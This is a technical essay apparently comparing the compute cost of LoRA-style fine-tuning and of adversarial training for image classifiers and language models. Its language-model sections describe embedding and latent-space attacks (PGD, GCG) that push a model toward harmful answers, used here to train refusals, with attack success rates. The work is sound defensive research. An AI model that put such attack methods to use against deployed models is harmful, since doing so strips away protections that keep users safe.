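For that update, He et al. count 8N + 2n FLOPs per token for the two copies together, slightly less than the 8N + 12n that results from counting six FLOPs per adapter weight on each copy. The difference is less than 1% for an adapter 0.56% the size of the network.

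### Quantised backbones

The frozen model under an adapter is often called the backbone. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores it at 4 bits per weight and trains LoRA adapters on top. He and colleagues do the same in their CAT baseline, but still count the backbone's compute as they would for a dense model.

The dense estimate counts QLoRA's multiplications correctly. QLoRA converts each weight back to a 16-bit number whenever a layer uses it and then multiplies in 16 bits, so the matrix products are as large as they would be without quantization. The estimate omits the conversion itself. If converting a weight takes two operations, one to look up the value and one to scale it, the forward and backward passes together add four operations per weight. The matrix products take 2,048 FLOPs per weight on a single 512-token example, so the conversion adds about 0.2%. Larger batches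 reduce this percentage because one conversion serves every token in the batch.

Dettmers and colleagues report that fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model takes less than 48 GB of memory with QLoRA, compared with more than 780 GB for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. Adapter runs on small GPUs often save more memory by recomputing the forward pass. Recomputing all of it once adds 2ND to any method, so LoRA takes 6ND and full training takes 8ND. This raises LoRA's share of full-training compute from two-thirds to three-quarters.

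### Measured speed

Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 at 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA was 1.33 times as fast. It would have been 1.5 times as fast if time were proportional to FLOPs.

On smaller models, LoRA can be slower than full fine-tuning. Ko timed three models of 0.3 to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100 GPU, with four texts per batch and 512 or 1,024 tokens in each text. The forward and backward passes together took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA. These times exclude the weight update, which is quicker with an adapter.

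*LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song et al., 2025) traced the slowdown to memory traffic. Adding an adapter to a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 layer lowered throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. The adapter's matrices are so thin that the GPU spends most of its time on them reading and writing large activations, not multiplying. Total traffic to and from GPU memory rose by a factor of 2.64. Doubling the rank from 16 to 32 made little difference, which also suggests that arithmetic was not the bottleneck.

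These slowdowns cancel LoRA's whole advantage on such a layer. A 40% drop in throughput makes the forward pass take 1.67 times as long, and a 36% drop makes the backward pass take 1.56 times as long. If each large product takes one unit of time, the layer takes about 3.2 units with an adapter and 3 with full fine-tuning.

Better software can recover part of the lost speed. Zhu and colleagues combined several of the adapter's operations into single GPU programs, which made the adapted layers 1.27 times as fast on average. Ko's PaCA run avoided the extra modules, and LoRA took 20% longer than PaCA on the same model with the same number of trainable weights.

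LoRA can also have an advantage when training runs across many GPUs, because *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* notes that fewer trainable weights mean less data to exchange between devices. But *ST-LoRA* (2026), which trains several LoRA adapters for image segmentation in agriculture, concludes from its own results and earlier work that LoRA's advantage is in parameters, storage and data transfer, and that it does not clearly reduce training computation.

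Using less compute per pass lowers the total only if training doesn't need enough extra passes to cancel the saving. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as much per example as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, if the adapter has enough capacity and covers all the layers. LoRA did worse on datasets too large for the adapter, and sometimes with large batches.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives a less favourable case. It counts LoRA at 4N + 6n FLOPs per token and compares the compute a 0.6-billion-parameter model needs to reach a fixed level on a reasoning task. Compared with full fine-tuning, a rank-8 adapter needed 1.56 times as many steps and 0.95 times the compute, and a rank-64 adapter needed 1.13 times as many steps and 0.85 times the compute. These ratios are rough because each setting had only one run.

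### Side networks

LoRA and ReFT need a backward pass through the backbone because frozen layers lie between the adapter and the loss. A side network avoids this by running next to the backbone. In the ladder design studied by Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder Up, Memory Down*, small trainable layers read the backbone's hidden states, and the output of the last one is added to the backbone's output. The gradient travels back only through the small layers, so the compute per token is

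$$C_{\text{side}} \approx 2N + 6n$$

With a side network of 1% of the backbone's size, this comes to 2.06N, about half of LoRA's total.

The side network has to be small for this to work. *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation* (2026) uses a side network with the same structure as the backbone but a smaller width. At half the backbone's width, it would have about a quarter of the parameters, and the total compute would be 3.5N, slightly more than for ReFT at layer 8. At an eighth of the width, the total would be 2.1N.

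Zheng and colleagues compare their ladder with QLoRA, which they count at 6(N + n) FLOPs per token, about three times the ladder's compute. That count includes weight gradients for the backbone, which QLoRA doesn't compute. It would be about right for a run that recomputes its forward pass, but they justify it by the backward pass through the backbone. Without the backbone's weight gradients, the count is 4N + 6n, about twice the ladder's, so QLoRA needs a third less compute to reach any given loss than their curves show. This correction doesn't affect their main finding, which is about how steeply the loss falls as compute grows, because it only changes QLoRA's compute by a constant factor.

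On an A100, training on 100,000 examples also took about half as long with the ladder as with QLoRA, about one hour compared with about two. This is only a loose check on the FLOP count, because the ladder processed twice as many examples at a time.

The ladder also roughly halved peak memory, since the program doesn't have to keep the backbone's activations for a backward pass. Accuracy was slightly lower. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the ladder solved 68.9% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and QLoRA solved 70.4%.

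In adversarial training, a side network would reduce the compute for only the outer update. Each PGD step on the embeddings still takes 4ND FLOPs, because the output depends on the input through the backbone.

Zheng and colleagues also suggest running the backbone over the training texts once, saving its activations to disk and training the ladder on those. About 200 GB was enough for 30,000 sequences. This removes the repeated forward passes over clean text but not those over attacked examples, because every new alteration changes the hidden states above the point of attack.

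## What does one training step cost for image classifiers?

Researchers first compared the compute of adversarial training methods on image classifiers, where a training step has only a few parts. The 2ND rule doesn't hold for convolutional layers, so the easiest unit is one forward pass over the batch. A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes 1 unit, and a full backward pass takes 2. An ordinary training step takes 3, because it consists of a forward pass and a full backward pass.

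### PGD training

Each PGD step needs a forward pass and an input-gradient pass, so it takes 2. The outer update is an ordinary training step on the altered image and takes 3. It can't reuse the attack's last forward pass, because the attack changes the image once more after that pass. With $k$ attack steps, the total and its ratio to ordinary training are

$$C_{\text{PGD}} = 2k+3, \qquad \frac{C_{\text{PGD}}}{3} = 1+\tfrac{2}{3}k$$

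Typical research code defaults to ten attack steps, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). With ten attack steps, one training step takes as much compute as 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary training step.

The formula assumes that the attack skips the weight gradients. The PGD code in torchattacks, an open-source attack library, skips them on current versions of PyTorch because it requests only the image's gradient. An attack that also computes the weight gradients takes as much compute as 3 forward passes per step, which brings the total for a training step with ten attack steps to 33.

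### The TRADES loss

Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes instead of 23 for ten steps because they train with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images. One term measures the error on the clean image, and the other measures how much the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images differ. The attack is designed to maximize this difference, so both the attack and the update need the clean image's output.

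| Part of the training step | Passes | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps | 10 forward, 10 input-gradient | 20 |
| Clean outputs for the attack to compare against | 1 forward | 1 |
| Clean and attacked outputs for the loss | 2 forward | 2 |
| Weight gradients | 1 full backward over both sets of images | 4 |
| Total | | 27 |

In TRADES, the backward pass takes as much compute as 4 forward passes instead of 2, because the loss depends on two outputs per image, which doubles the batch. A training step with $k$ attack steps takes the equivalent of $2k+7$ forward passes, which is nine times the compute of ordinary training when $k=10$. For any $k$, TRADES takes the equivalent of 4 more forward passes than plain PGD training.

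Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a program could avoid one forward pass by using the same clean outputs for the attack and the loss, reducing the total from 27 to 26. Recomputing the clean outputs at every attack step would instead add nine forward passes to the 27, for a total of 36.

The total of 27 matches what Bartoldson and colleagues measured with PyTorch's FLOP counter. Counting every input gradient as two forward passes would instead give 37, or 12.3 times the compute of ordinary training.

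For their networks, Bartoldson and colleagues replace the familiar 6ND with 7,822ND, where D is the number of images. The architecture explains most of this large constant. A WideResNet has three stages, and each new stage doubles the number of channels and halves the image's height and width. A typical layer in the next stage then has four times as many weights but applies each one at a quarter as many positions. On a 32 × 32 image, the average number of uses per weight is about

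$$\frac{1\times1024 + 4\times256 + 16\times64}{1+4+16} \approx 146$$

Two FLOPs per use and 27 forward passes give about 7,900 FLOPs per weight and image, within about 1% of the published constant.

### Counting gradient computations

Earlier papers usually counted gradient computations rather than FLOPs, and treated them all as equal. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reason that a forward and backward pass for the image takes about as much compute as one for the weights. PGD training uses $k$ passes for the image and one for the weights, so it takes "roughly K+1 times more computation" than ordinary training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same ratio.

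This habit is equivalent to counting every backward pass as 4ND. Each attack step then takes 3 forward passes, as much as an ordinary training step, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{3k+3}{3} = k+1$$

The table compares the two conventions. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the usual single-step attack.

| Training method | Forward passes, input gradient as 1 | Relative to ordinary training | Forward passes, input gradient as 2 | Relative to ordinary training |
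|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Single-step (FGSM) | 5 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 17 | 5.7 | 24 | 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 23 | 7.7 | 33 | 11 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 27 | 9 | 37 | 12.3 |

For plain PGD, the older count is 20% higher with one attack step and 43% higher with ten. The gap approaches 50% as the number of attack steps grows.

Some papers leave out the outer update as well. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes ten-step PGD training as ten times as expensive as its own single-step method. The FLOP count gives 23/5, or 4.6, and the count of gradient computations gives 11/2, or 5.5. A ratio of ten comes from comparing only the attack steps. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, use both habits. They describe PGD training with N steps as typically N times slower than ordinary training, but count single-step training as two epochs of ordinary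 training, not one. (An epoch is one pass over the training data.)

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still counts passes, listing forward and backward passes separately: 2 of each for single-step training, 11 of each for ten-step PGD, and 12 forward and 11 backward for TRADES. Separate counts are better than a single ratio because readers can decide how much compute to assign to each backward pass. But readers need to know that ten of the eleven backward passes for TRADES compute only input gradients, and that the last one covers two sets of images. With those corrections, TRADES takes the equivalent of 12 + 10 + 4 = 26 forward passes, the same as Bartoldson and colleagues' count with the clean outputs reused.

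Published training times fall between the two conventions' predictions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues report 811 minutes for ordinary training, 2,053 for two-step PGD and 5,157 for seven-step PGD. These times are almost exactly 811 minutes plus 621 for each attack step. An attack step took 77% as long as an ordinary training step, compared with 67% predicted by the FLOP count and 100% by the older count. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the same calculation gives 85%.

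In Wong and colleagues' faster code, an attack step took about as long as an ordinary training step. Seven-step PGD took 104.9 seconds per epoch, 8.0 times the 13.1 seconds for a method with no separate attack passes. We would expect this ratio if the attack computed weight gradients and then discarded them, but other overheads could also produce it.

### "Free" training

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" training is the method with no separate attack passes. Extending the backward pass through the first layer also gives the gradient for the image, so one backward pass can serve both the weight update and the attack. This extension adds very little compute in a typical image classifier, because the first layer reads only three colour channels.

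One backward pass gives only one attack step, however, and a single step makes a weak attack. The method therefore trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row. Each repetition runs as follows:

1. The model runs forward on the images with their current alteration.
2. A single backward pass computes the gradients for the weights and the images.
3. The optimiser updates the weights.
4. The image gradient changes the alteration by a full-size step, and clipping returns it to the allowed range.

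The next repetition trains on the new alteration. After $m$ repetitions, the next batch starts from the alteration left over from the previous one.

Each repetition takes as much compute as 3 forward passes, so a batch takes $3m$. To keep the total the same as for ordinary training, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by $m$. With $m=8$, training makes as many weight updates as before but goes through the dataset an eighth as many times. The drawbacks are that each attack step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that the model is trained on the same images several times in a row. Even without an attack, repeating batches lowers accuracy when $m$ is large.

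On CIFAR-10, free training with $m=8$ took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the free-trained model classified 46.8% of images correctly and the PGD-trained model 45.8%. Accuracy on clean images was 86.0% with free training, 87.3% with PGD training and 95.0% with ordinary training.

SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, uses the same by-product of the weight update, the image gradient, for a different purpose. It compares this gradient with the one from the attack to estimate how sharply the loss curves, then adjusts the attack's step size for the next batch. SORA still takes about 5 forward passes per training step, like other single-step methods.

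### The single-step reply

Wong and colleagues found that a separate single-step attack could work about as well as free training if it started from a randomly altered image. Earlier attempts had usually started from the unaltered image. In the team's tests on CIFAR-10, training with an unaltered start gave 0% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, while a random start gave 44%. A somewhat larger step raised this to 46%.

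A single-step update takes as much compute as 5 forward passes and a free update takes as much as 3, so single-step training's advantage had to come from needing fewer updates. Wong and colleagues looked for the fewest epochs each method needed to reach 45% accuracy under attack. The table multiplies their epoch counts by the compute per step under each convention. For free training, each repetition of a batch counts towards the epochs.

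| Method | Epochs | Forward passes per training image, input gradient as 1 | Forward passes per training image, input gradient as 2 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 170 | 240 | 17.5 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 80 | 240 | 240 | 17.4 |
| Single-step | 15 | 75 | 90 | 6.3 |

Single-step training needs the least compute under either convention. The order of PGD and free training depends on how many forward passes an input gradient counts as. If it counts as two, they tie, as they did in measured time. If it counts as one, PGD training needs 29% less compute than free training, which was designed to replace it. The tie in measured time is specific to this code, and a PGD implementation that skipped the weight gradients might have finished sooner.

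In 2020, Wong and colleagues reported that robust training on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 10 hours to 6 minutes. Little of that hundredfold reduction came from changing the attack. The original free-training code took 674 minutes on their hardware, but free training took only 17.4 minutes with a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needed fewer epochs. Switching from free to single-step training then made it 2.8 times faster. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, they reported 12 hours against about 50 for free training, but the single-step run also used smaller images for most of its epochs. The step counts still apply, but these times are specific to the hardware and training recipes of 2019.

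Single-step training can fail in a way that compute per step doesn't measure. In what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, the model's accuracy under a PGD attack suddenly drops to about 0%, although it still withstands the single-step attack it trains on. In one of their tests, raising the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 caused this failure.

Teymourian and colleagues tested whether the remedies work on other data, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' random start gave 42.5% accuracy and ten-step PGD training gave 46.2%. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, random start gave 1.0%, the method from *Make Some Noise* 1.9%, SORA 35.5%, and PGD 50.7%.

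Failed runs can cancel out the compute saved by single-step training. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method no longer counts as fast if it needs several runs to find settings that work. Each training step takes the compute of 5 forward passes with a single-step attack and 23 with ten-step PGD, so five single-step runs take more compute than one PGD run of the same length.

### The 2026 benchmark

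In the most systematic comparison of these methods, *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measure total GPU training time and peak memory rather than passes or FLOPs. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with the same network, optimiser and batch size, without extra data. Each result is the average of three runs. They argue that earlier comparisons differed in architecture, training schedule and synthetic data, so readers couldn't tell what the training method itself had contributed.

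| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.6% | 1,824 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| Free training | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| Single-step with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Single-step without random start | 37.3% | 1,996 |

NuAT, LIET and FGSM-RS-CS are newer single-step methods with added measures to stabilise training. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less compute. The strength of that conclusion depends on which PGD result is the baseline. Pan and Yao say they apply weight averaging, which smooths the weights during training, to every method. Yet they list PGD both with and without averaging, and the two results differ by six percentage points.

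No single-step method beats the stronger version, PGD with weight averaging, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with larger images, LIET scores 19.9% against PGD's 19.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. The time saving is much clearer, since LIET took 37% as long as PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40% as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

Training every method for 100 epochs is fair in one respect, but it doesn't equalise compute or give each method the number of epochs that suits it. Wong and colleagues found that this number varied a great deal between methods.

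Readers can't easily convert the times into step counts either, because Pan and Yao don't state how many PGD steps they used in training. PGD training took 3.5 times as long as single-step training on CIFAR-10. If time were proportional to FLOPs, PGD would have used about seven attack steps if an input gradient counts as one forward pass, or about six if it counts as two.

The training times reflect some work that a count of passes leaves out. GradAlign, a method that penalises differences between the input gradients at neighbouring points, has 3 forward and 2 backward passes in Teymourian and colleagues' list, only one forward pass more than plain single-step training. In the benchmark it took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as long as single-step training with a random start. Its penalty is a function of gradients, so the weight update has to differentiate through a backward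 pass. Computing one input gradient takes as much compute as 2 forward passes, and differentiating through it takes about 4 more, since each matrix product again requires two others. A single penalised gradient can therefore need more compute than a whole single-step update.

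## What does one training step cost for the language-model methods?

CAT, LAT and a newer method from He and colleagues all run PGD inside every training step, so a short formula gives the compute of each. The natural unit is NT, the number of parameters times the number of tokens in one example. A forward pass takes 2NT FLOPs and ordinary training takes 6NT. In the experiments of He and colleagues, CAT took 48NT and LAT took 42NT to 43.5NT. But CAT ran ten attack steps and LAT ran eight. If both had run eight, CAT would have needed less compute.

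### How CAT and LAT work

Xhonneux and colleagues designed CAT for chat models. Each adversarial example pairs a harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Ten PGD steps shift the request's embeddings to make the harmful answer more likely, while keeping each embedding close to its starting point. The outer update then trains the model on the shifted embeddings to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Training includes about seven ordinary chat examples for each attacked one, because a model trained only to refuse may start refusing everything.

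Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT uses similar data, but PGD shifts hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The attack raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal, so each PGD step has to run the model on both answers. Each PGD step can therefore take up to 8NT FLOPs, compared with 4NT for CAT, whose attack uses only the harmful answer.

Attacking several layers at once adds almost no compute, because one backward pass produces the gradient for every hidden state it goes through. Sheshadri and colleagues list the same relative compute, nine times that of refusal training, for attacking the embeddings alone and for attacking the embeddings and all four layers together.

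He et al. adapted CAT and LAT to classification, where each example has one correct label. The attack raises the loss on that label, and the outer update uses a clean and an attacked copy of the text. Their version of CAT alters the embeddings and trains a LoRA adapter. Their version of LAT alters the hidden states of the last 20 tokens at one layer and trains every weight. The formulas below describe these versions.

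### The formulas for CAT and LAT

With $k$ attack steps, the formula for CAT is

$$C_{\text{CAT}} = \underbrace{4kNT}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{4NT}_{\text{two forward passes}} + \underbrace{4NT}_{\text{two backward passes}} + \,2N_{\text{LoRA}}T \;\approx\; (4k+8)NT$$

Each attack step needs a forward pass and an input-gradient pass through the whole model. The update runs one forward pass on the clean copy and one on the attacked copy. The backward passes take 2NT each instead of 4NT because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. The last term is for the adapter's own weights and is about 0.01NT on Llama-3.1-8B.

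The formula for LAT is

$$C_{\text{LAT}} = \underbrace{2(k+3)NT}_{\text{forward passes}} + \underbrace{2k\rho NT}_{\text{attack gradients}} + \underbrace{8NT}_{\text{two full backward passes}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of layers above the attacked one, as in the partial-depth rule. On Llama-3.1-8B the attack is at layer 4 of 32, counting from zero, so $\rho$ is 27/32. There are three forward passes outside the attack: one on the clean text, one on the attacked text, and one that He and colleagues call a "shape-capture" pass. Judging by its name, this last pass only finds the dimensions of the hidden states so that the program can create an alteration of the right size.

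The table applies the formulas to Llama-3.1-8B. $N$ is 7.5 billion instead of 8 billion because it excludes the output layer, which the classifier doesn't use. For a 512-token example, $NT$ is 3.84 trillion.

| Part of the training step | CAT, 10 attack steps | CAT, 8 attack steps | LAT, 8 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes in the attack | 20NT | 16NT | 16NT |
| Input gradients in the attack | 20NT | 16NT | 13.5NT |
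| Clean and attacked forward passes | 4NT | 4NT | 4NT |
| Backward passes in the update | 4NT | 4NT | 8NT |
| Shape-capture pass | none | none | 2NT |
| Total | 48NT | 40NT | 43.5NT |
| Trillion FLOPs | 184.3 | 153.6 | 167.0 |

The formulas match the figures that He and colleagues report, 184.5 trillion FLOPs for CAT and 167.0 trillion for LAT, to within about 0.1%. The column for CAT with eight attack steps is hypothetical. With eight steps, CAT would take 8% less compute than LAT, whereas in the published figures it takes 10% more.

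The same reversal happens on the other two models.

| Model | Layer attacked by LAT | LAT, 8 attack steps (published) | CAT, 10 attack steps (published) | CAT, 8 attack steps (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 32 | 167.0 | 184.5 | 153.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 of 36 | 66.4 | 75.9 | 63.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4 of 24 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 26.8 |

All figures are in trillions of FLOPs per 512-token example. The formulas reproduce the published figures for both methods on the two smaller models as well.

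When both methods use the same number of attack steps, the difference between them is

$$C_{\text{LAT}} - C_{\text{CAT}} \approx \big[\,6 - 2k(1-\rho)\,\big]NT$$

LAT uses 6NT more compute than CAT before counting what it saves by stopping the backward pass early. Of this, 4NT is for weight gradients, which LoRA avoids, and 2NT is for the shape-capture pass. On Llama, stopping early saves only 0.31NT per attack step, so LAT would need at least 20 attack steps to use less compute than CAT.

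Neither part of the 6 comes from attacking hidden states instead of embeddings. If LAT also trained a LoRA adapter and skipped the shape-capture pass, it would take about 37.5NT with eight attack steps, compared with CAT's 40NT. Latent attacks therefore use slightly less compute than embedding attacks, but in these experiments the choice of trainable weights has a larger effect.

The number of attack steps has a much larger effect. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a single step with CAPO, their variant of CAT without ordinary chat data. By the formula, going from ten steps to one lowers the compute per attacked example from 48NT to 12NT. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, GCG succeeded on 70% of requests before training, 17.5% after ten-step training and 7.5% after one-step training. Scores on general benchmarks were somewhat lower with one step. The test used only 40 requests, so the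 two training runs differ by just four requests, but the result suggests that CAPO may not need ten steps.

Both CAPO totals omit two forward passes per example, or 4NT, which the loss requires to compare the trained model with the original one. The original model never changes, so a program could compute its outputs once and reuse them in every epoch.

### An adapter and a pruned surrogate

He et al. change LAT in two ways. They train a ReFT adapter at one layer instead of training all the weights. They also run PGD on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate, and apply the resulting alteration to the full model.

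To make the surrogate, they score every neuron in the MLP blocks on a small set of clean training examples. For each token, they multiply the neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then sum the absolute values over all tokens and examples. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is active and changing it would affect the loss. They rank the neurons of all layers together and remove the lowest-scoring 25%.

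The original weights stay frozen, so the program needs to prune the model just once per run. Only the adapter changes, and the program copies its current version into the surrogate before each attack. If training updated all the weights, the surrogate would gradually stop resembling the model unless the program kept rebuilding it.

One training step takes

$$C = \underbrace{4NT}_{\text{two forward passes}} + \underbrace{4\rho_r NT}_{\text{two backward passes}} + \underbrace{2k(1+\rho_a)N_sT}_{\text{attack on the surrogate}}$$

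Here $\rho_r$ and $\rho_a$ are the shares of layers above the adapter and above the attack, and $N_s$ is the surrogate's parameter count. The adapter's weights add a negligible term. He et al. estimate $N_s$ as $N(1-f r)$, where $f$ is the share of parameters in MLP blocks and $r$ is the fraction of neurons pruned. If $f$ is two-thirds and $r$ is 25%, $N_s$ is five-sixths of $N$.

Attacks found on the surrogate transfer to the model only if the two are similar enough. He and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with Pythia-1.4B, where GCG succeeded on 97% of examples before any adversarial training. The table combines their success rates with the compute from the formula.

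| Neurons pruned | Compute relative to no pruning | GCG success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26% |
| 25% | 86% | 33% |
| 50% | 72% | 89% |
| 75% | 58% | 95% |

Pruning at least half the neurons leaves the model almost as vulnerable as it was without adversarial training. The choice of neurons matters as much as their number, since removing a random 25% gave an attack success rate of 95%. But on a spam-detection dataset, pruning 25% strengthened the defence, lowering GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%.

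He et al. say that 25% pruning cuts the compute for the whole training step by about 20%, more than the 14% in the table. Their own estimate of the MLP share implies a smaller saving. By that estimate, the pruned surrogate has five-sixths of the parameters, which cuts the attack's compute by 16.7%. The saving on the whole step must be below 16.7% because pruning doesn't affect the outer update.

Running fewer attack steps is a simple alternative to pruning. With eight attack steps, reducing the compute of each by a sixth saves as much as removing one and a third steps. A useful baseline for the surrogate would therefore be an attack of six or seven steps on the full model, which needs no scoring or pruning.

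### Where the 29.6% saving comes from

He and colleagues report that their method uses 29.6% less compute per training step than LAT, averaged over the three models. This figure combines the effects of several changes, which the formulas can separate. The table starts from LAT and applies the changes one at a time, in row order. Each entry is a percentage of LAT's compute on that model, and the pruning row is the remainder of the published saving after accounting for the other changes.

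| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shape-capture pass | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| ReFT adapter instead of full training | 11.8 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| Attack at a later layer | 0 | 10.6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Pruned surrogate | about 0 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
| Published saving | 16.3 | 41.0 | 31.5 | 29.6 |

Nearly half of the average saving comes from the adapter, and about a quarter from the surrogate.

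The shape-capture pass accounts for about a sixth of the saving. LAT's formula includes this pass and the new method's doesn't, although both methods need the dimensions of the hidden states. LAT could get them from the clean forward pass, which it runs anyway, so this part of the saving reflects how He and colleagues programmed the baseline.

The later attack layer affects the compute saving only on Qwen, where LAT attacks layer 8 and the new method attacks layer 18. Attacking a later layer shortens every backward pass in the attack. The saving on Qwen would fall from 41% to about 32% if both methods attacked layer 8, and to 34% if both attacked layer 18.

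The layers differ because He and colleagues tested several for LAT and reported the best setting. Comparing each method at its best setting is reasonable for choosing which one to use. But the 41% doesn't measure how much compute the adapter and the surrogate save, because LAT could also attack layer 18, perhaps with a different level of robustness.

The new method is also less robust than LAT. After training with LAT, GCG succeeded on 2% of examples on Llama, 10% on Qwen and 14% on Pythia, compared with 15%, 26% and 33% after training with the new method. The new method did better than CAT on Qwen, where CAT's rate was 35%, but worse on the other two models. Random suffixes on Qwen succeeded 38% of the time with the new method, compared with 6% for LAT and 3% for CAT.

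### The figure for Llama

Pruning shows no saving on Llama, which is odd because He and colleagues say they used 25% pruning in all their main experiments. The next table compares their published figures with the formula, assuming an MLP share of two-thirds.

| Model | Published | Formula without pruning | Formula with 25% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 139.8 | 139.7 | 120.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 39.2 | 46.6 | 40.4 |
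| Pythia-1.4B | 19.6 | 23.1 | 19.9 |

The Qwen and Pythia figures are close to the formula with pruning. The Llama figure is 16% higher than that formula gives, but it matches the formula without pruning to within 0.1%. Using a more exact MLP share makes the 16% gap slightly larger. The MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B hold about three-quarters of the 7.5 billion parameters, which gives about 118 trillion FLOPs with pruning.

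The cause is unknown. The training run may have used a pruned surrogate while the compute estimate left out the pruning. In that case the method saves more than He and colleagues report, about 29% on Llama and 34% on average. Or the attack may have run on the full model. Then the compute figure is right, but the 15% success rate on Llama doesn't measure how well a pruned surrogate works at that size.

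### Arithmetic that the attack could avoid

The formulas for LAT and the new method count a complete forward pass in every attack step, but a program could store the hidden states at the attacked layer and start each step from there. This would lower the forward part of the attack from $2kNT$ to $2k\rho NT$. On Llama, it would save 2.5NT out of 43.5NT. On Qwen, it would save 4NT for LAT at layer 8 and 8.4NT for an unpruned attack at layer 18, which has more layers below it. Storing the states in both methods and dropping the shape-capture pass would raise the new method's saving on Qwen from 41% to 50%. If both methods attacked layer 8, that saving would be only 30%.

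Altering only the last tokens of a text can save much more compute. In models like Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so when LAT alters the last 20 tokens of a 512-token text, the activations of the first 492 stay the same in every layer. A program could process those 492 tokens once, store what later tokens need from them, and run each attack step on only the last 20.

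The attack on Llama would then take about 1.2NT instead of 29.5NT, and the whole training step about 15NT instead of 43.5NT. A pruned surrogate could save at most a sixth of that 1.2NT. He and colleagues list 120 token positions for their own method, so the same technique would reduce the compute for an unpruned attack on Llama from 29.5NT to about 6.9NT.

This shortcut works only if the attack is confined to the end of the text. It wouldn't help their version of CAT, which can alter the embedding of every token. It would also do little for the chat version of LAT, which alters the request. The answer comes after the request and depends on it, so the program has to process both again at every attack step.

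Both kinds of reuse would take more programming, so it is reasonable to leave them out when estimating the compute of existing code. But the formulas then give the compute of one implementation rather than the minimum the method needs.

### Converting other papers' units

The papers that introduced these methods don't report FLOPs. Xhonneux and colleagues count passes, and their tally for CAT is detailed enough to convert. Each training iteration has 54 ordinary examples and 8 attacked ones:

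$$54 + 2\cdot 8 + 10\cdot 8 = 150 \text{ forward passes, and 150 backward passes}$$

The middle term is doubled because the update uses both the refusal and the harmful answer. The last term is for the ten attack steps. (The 54 may be a slip, since a batch of 64 with 8 attacked examples leaves 56, but the correction would add only 1.3% to the total.)

Because CAT trains a LoRA adapter, every one of these passes takes about 2NT. The 300 passes therefore take 600NT per iteration, or 75NT per attacked example:

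| Part of the training step | Compute per attacked example |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 40NT |
| Update on the refusal and the harmful answer | 8NT |
| Update on ordinary chat examples | 27NT |
| Total | 75NT |

Without the ordinary examples, the total is 48NT, which happens to match the classification version because one update uses two answers and the other uses two copies of the text. With the ordinary examples included, the chat version takes 56% more compute per attacked example, so anyone giving a figure "per example" has to specify which examples it counts.

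The whole CAT run has 780 iterations and 234,000 passes. For a model with seven billion parameters and texts of 256 tokens, the maximum length in these experiments, each pass takes $3.6\times10^{12}$ FLOPs and the run takes about $8.4\times10^{17}$ FLOPs. With full training instead of LoRA, the 70 backward passes in each update would take 4NT each, and the total would be 23% higher.

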